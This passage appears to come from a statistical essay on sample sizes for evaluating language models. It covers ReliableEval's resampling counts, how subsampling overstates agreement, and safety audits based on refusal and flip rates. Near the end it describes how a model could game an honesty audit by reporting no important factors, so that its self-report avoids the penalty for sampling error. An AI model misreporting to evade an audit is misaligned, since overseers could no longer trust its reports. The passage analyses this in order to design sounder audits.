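Lior and colleagues choose the number of samples more systematically. In ReliableEval, they aim for a margin of 0.01 and an error probability of 0.1. Each sample is a resampling of a whole benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, each resampling varies the wording of the instructions, the order and numbering of the options, and the separators between them. The model answers all the questions in this format, which gives one accuracy score.

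Lior and colleagues first ran a reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 100 resamplings of each benchmark. For every smaller number n, they took subsets of n scores and computed how far each subset's mean and variance were from those of all 100. The required number is the smallest n for which the 95th percentile of these deviations is at most 0.01. They then evaluated all the models with that many resamplings.

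Lior and colleagues plot the required number of resamplings, which differs between benchmarks and between models. Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 in every case because it allows for a variance of 1/4, but the accuracy of a whole benchmark varies far less than a single yes-or-no answer. In the normal formula used for planning from a pilot, a lower variance reduces the number of resamplings proportionally. With z = 1.645 for 90% confidence and a margin of error of 0.01, that number is about 1.645² × variance / 0.01².

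| Benchmark | Questions per resampling | Variance, Llama-3.3-70B | Resamplings | Highest variance of the five models | Resamplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.0010 | 27 | 0.0051 (DeepSeek-V3) | 138 |
| MMLU | 5,700 | 0.0002 | 5 | 0.0031 (DeepSeek-V3) | 84 |
| SimpleQA | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0049 (Claude-3.7-Sonnet) | 133 |

The variances come from Lior and colleagues, and the formula gives the numbers of resamplings. The smallest results are rough because the variances have only four decimal places.

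For Llama-3.3-70B on GPQA Diamond, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 550 times as many resamplings as the 27 in the table. The variance is 250 times smaller than the inequality allows for, and the remaining factor of 2.2 comes from slack in the bound. Bernstein's inequality with the same known variance requires 260 resamplings. Most of those are needed to cover the possibility of a rare format that ruins the score, which the normal approximation does not account for.

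The variance is small because each score is an average over many questions. If 198 answers varied independently, the variance of their average could be at most 0.25/198, or 0.0013. For MMLU's 5,700 questions, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.00004. The measured variance for Llama-3.3-70B was about five times higher, so a change of format evidently affects many answers at once.

A small number of resamplings can therefore require many answers. Twenty-seven resamplings of GPQA Diamond require 5,346 answers and establish the model's average accuracy over different formats. An auditor who wants to know how often the chest-pain vignette flips can't base her sample size on that 27, because her outcomes are single answers with a variance of up to 1/4.

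Each SimpleQA resampling also draws a different 1,000 questions from about 4,000, so the variance reflects the choice of base inputs as well as the prompt format.

Choosing the number of resamplings from one reference model can make it too low for other models. Lior and colleagues found that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many resamplings as Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheap model can sometimes stand in for an expensive one. But if an evaluator used 27 resamplings for DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA Diamond, the margin would be about 2.3 percentage points instead of one, which could decide the ranking of models that score within a few points of each other. The reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, was also expensive to run, at $420 compared with $280 for the other four models combined.

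ReliableEval also requires the estimated variance to be within 0.01 of its true value, but this condition has almost no effect. The largest variance in the study was 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero, which is what a single score would give, meets the condition. An evaluator who wants to report how much accuracy varies between formats needs a much smaller margin for the variance than for the mean.

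### Why subsampling makes small samples look sufficient

ReliableEval and Larsen's study both treat the largest available sample as the truth and measure how well smaller subsets agree with it. In Larsen's data, agreement rises from 92.5% with one run to 95.1% with three, 96.3% with five, 97.8% with ten and 100% with 20. The last figure is 100% by construction, as Larsen states, because any sample agrees perfectly with itself. The figures for the next-largest subsets are also too high, because those subsets share many of their runs with the full 20.

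For averages, the finite-population correction gives the size of this effect. If σ² is the variance of one score, the mean of n independent scores has a variance of σ²/n around the true mean. Its variance around the mean of the N scores from which the evaluator drew it is only

(σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

With N = 100, a subset of 50 appears to have 71% of its real error, a subset of 80 appears to have 45%, and the full set appears to have none.

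The effect on ReliableEval depends on the model. ReliableEval's rule uses the 95th percentile of the absolute deviations, so it allows an error probability of 5% rather than the 10% that Lior and colleagues set. At 5%, the normal approximation gives 39 independent resamplings for Llama-3.3-70B on GPQA Diamond. Drawing subsets from the same 100 scores used as the reference would give 28. That is close to the 27 required at 10% because, in this case, the stricter percentile raises the number about as much as the overlap with the reference lowers it.

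For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation requires 196 resamplings, but the subset rule would give 67. The rule can never return more than 100, the size of the full set, and even 100 resamplings would leave a margin of 1.4 percentage points. With a reference sample of 1,000, the rule would give 164. An evaluator should therefore distrust the result whenever it is a large share of the reference sample.

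Overlap also inflates agreement between majority labels. Suppose a model refuses a request 60% of the time and helps the other 40%. Most of three runs will be refusals only 65% of the time. But if an evaluator treats the majority of five runs as the truth and picks three of those five at random, the two majorities will agree 83% of the time. The majority of the five runs is wrong 32% of the time, and the evaluator can't see this from the comparison. Larsen's results for single temperatures use five runs as the reference in the same way.

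Averaging over all prompts makes three runs look even better. For 68% of the prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's responses had the same label in all 20 runs, so any sample would have agreed with the reference. On the other 32%, a single run failed to match the majority about 23% of the time, and three runs about 15% of the time.

Identifying the majority response is also a different goal from finding failures. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, at least two of three runs will almost certainly be refusals, but there is an 86% chance that all three will be refusals and the audit will miss the unsafe response. Three runs may therefore be enough to describe the model's usual behaviour but far too few to support a safety claim.

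Zhang and colleagues use ten counterfactuals as their reference, which is too few to be reliable on its own. At a flip rate of 20%, an estimate from ten draws has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. An estimate from five draws can therefore be close to the ten-draw estimate but far from the true rate.

A running average that levels off, as in Broadwater's study, is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, for a similar reason. The nth yes-or-no outcome can move the average by at most 1/n, so the curve flattens whether or not it has reached the right value. After 50 runs of one prompt, the next run can move the estimate by no more than two percentage points, but if the true failure rate is 20%, the standard deviation of the estimate is still 5.7 points. Going from 50 to 100 runs reduces it to 4.0 points, the same proportional reduction as going from 10 to 20.

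An evaluator can avoid the overlap without collecting more data by splitting 100 scores at random into two groups of 50 and comparing their means. Because both means contain errors, the variance of their difference is twice the variance of one mean, so she halves it to get the variance of one mean. For majority labels, she can compare three runs with the majority label of the other 17, which excludes the runs she is testing but can still be wrong.

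### When a small sample is enough

A few samples per input are enough to support a claim about an average over many inputs, as the variance formula for two random draws showed. Parziale and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 18,096 pairs of questions, twelve for each of 1,508 topics, and 71.3% failed. Even if all twelve pairs on a topic always gave the same result, the standard error of this failure rate would be only 1.2 percentage points, assuming the topics are independent. Testing more pairs would not establish whether the similarity measure is a good one.

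A few runs per prompt can also rank two models if they differ enough. In Broadwater's study, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B failed 7.8%. For a claim about only the study's 90 prompts, three runs of each would give the difference a standard error of at most 2.9 points. The gap of 11.7 points is four times as large, so three runs per prompt would almost always rank the two models correctly.

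Broadwater seems to find the opposite. With three runs per prompt, Gemma's safety score was 0.978 and GPT-OSS's was 0.989, and Broadwater argues that shallow testing hid the difference between the models. But the number of runs changes only the precision of an average, not its expected value. Broadwater gives full credit for a safe response, half credit when the model doesn't clearly refuse a harmful request, and none for a harmful or incoherent response. Under this rule, the labels from the 100 runs give scores of 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS, which are 10.2 and 6.5 points lower than the three-run scores. Random error is unlikely to explain these gaps, because it should be below two points in the three-run scores, with 270 responses per model. Something other than the number of runs must differ between the two evaluations.

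More runs do change the share of prompts without any failure, which Broadwater also reports, just as more rewordings change the any-variant rate.

Ranking individual inputs is much harder than ranking models. Suppose one vignette has a flip rate of 5% and another 20%. With three counterfactuals of each, the less stable vignette shows more flips 43% of the time. They tie 49% of the time, usually because neither flips, and the order is wrong in the remaining 8%.

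A small sample can still work as a first screen. An auditor with 500 vignettes could draw three counterfactuals of each, 1,500 in total, and would see at least one flip in 87.5% of the vignettes whose answers flip half the time. Each flip is real if the scoring is right, so the developer can start on those cases immediately. For most purposes, the vignettes without a flip remain untested, because 86% of vignettes with a 5% flip rate would show no flip in three draws.

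Zhang and colleagues' defence of three counterfactuals, mentioned earlier, rests on how they reward honest reports. They penalize the squared difference between the influence r that the model reports for a factor and the measured flip rate. If the true flip rate is p, the average penalty is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

The second term comes from sampling error and doesn't depend on the report, so the honest report, r = p, has the lowest average penalty even with a single counterfactual.

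This argument holds only if the auditor chooses which factors to check without regard to the report. If she mostly checks the factors that the report lists as important, a model can avoid the penalty for sampling error by listing none. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues set aside part of the audit for checks that don't depend on the report, and this part must be larger when n is small. If every factor has a flip rate of 20%, their formula requires more than 57% of the audit to be set aside with three counterfactuals per factor, but only 29% with ten. In their tests on the social bias questions, 10% was enough.

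Cost is often the practical reason for a small sample, but it can be a weak one. Broadwater estimates that testing a model on 225 prompts costs about $0.06 with three runs per prompt and $0.95 with 50, including the judge. Cost matters more if a clinician has to check every counterfactual or each run is a long task for an AI agent. For short answers that a program can score, an evaluator can usually afford the 59 draws per input that rule out a 5% flip rate.
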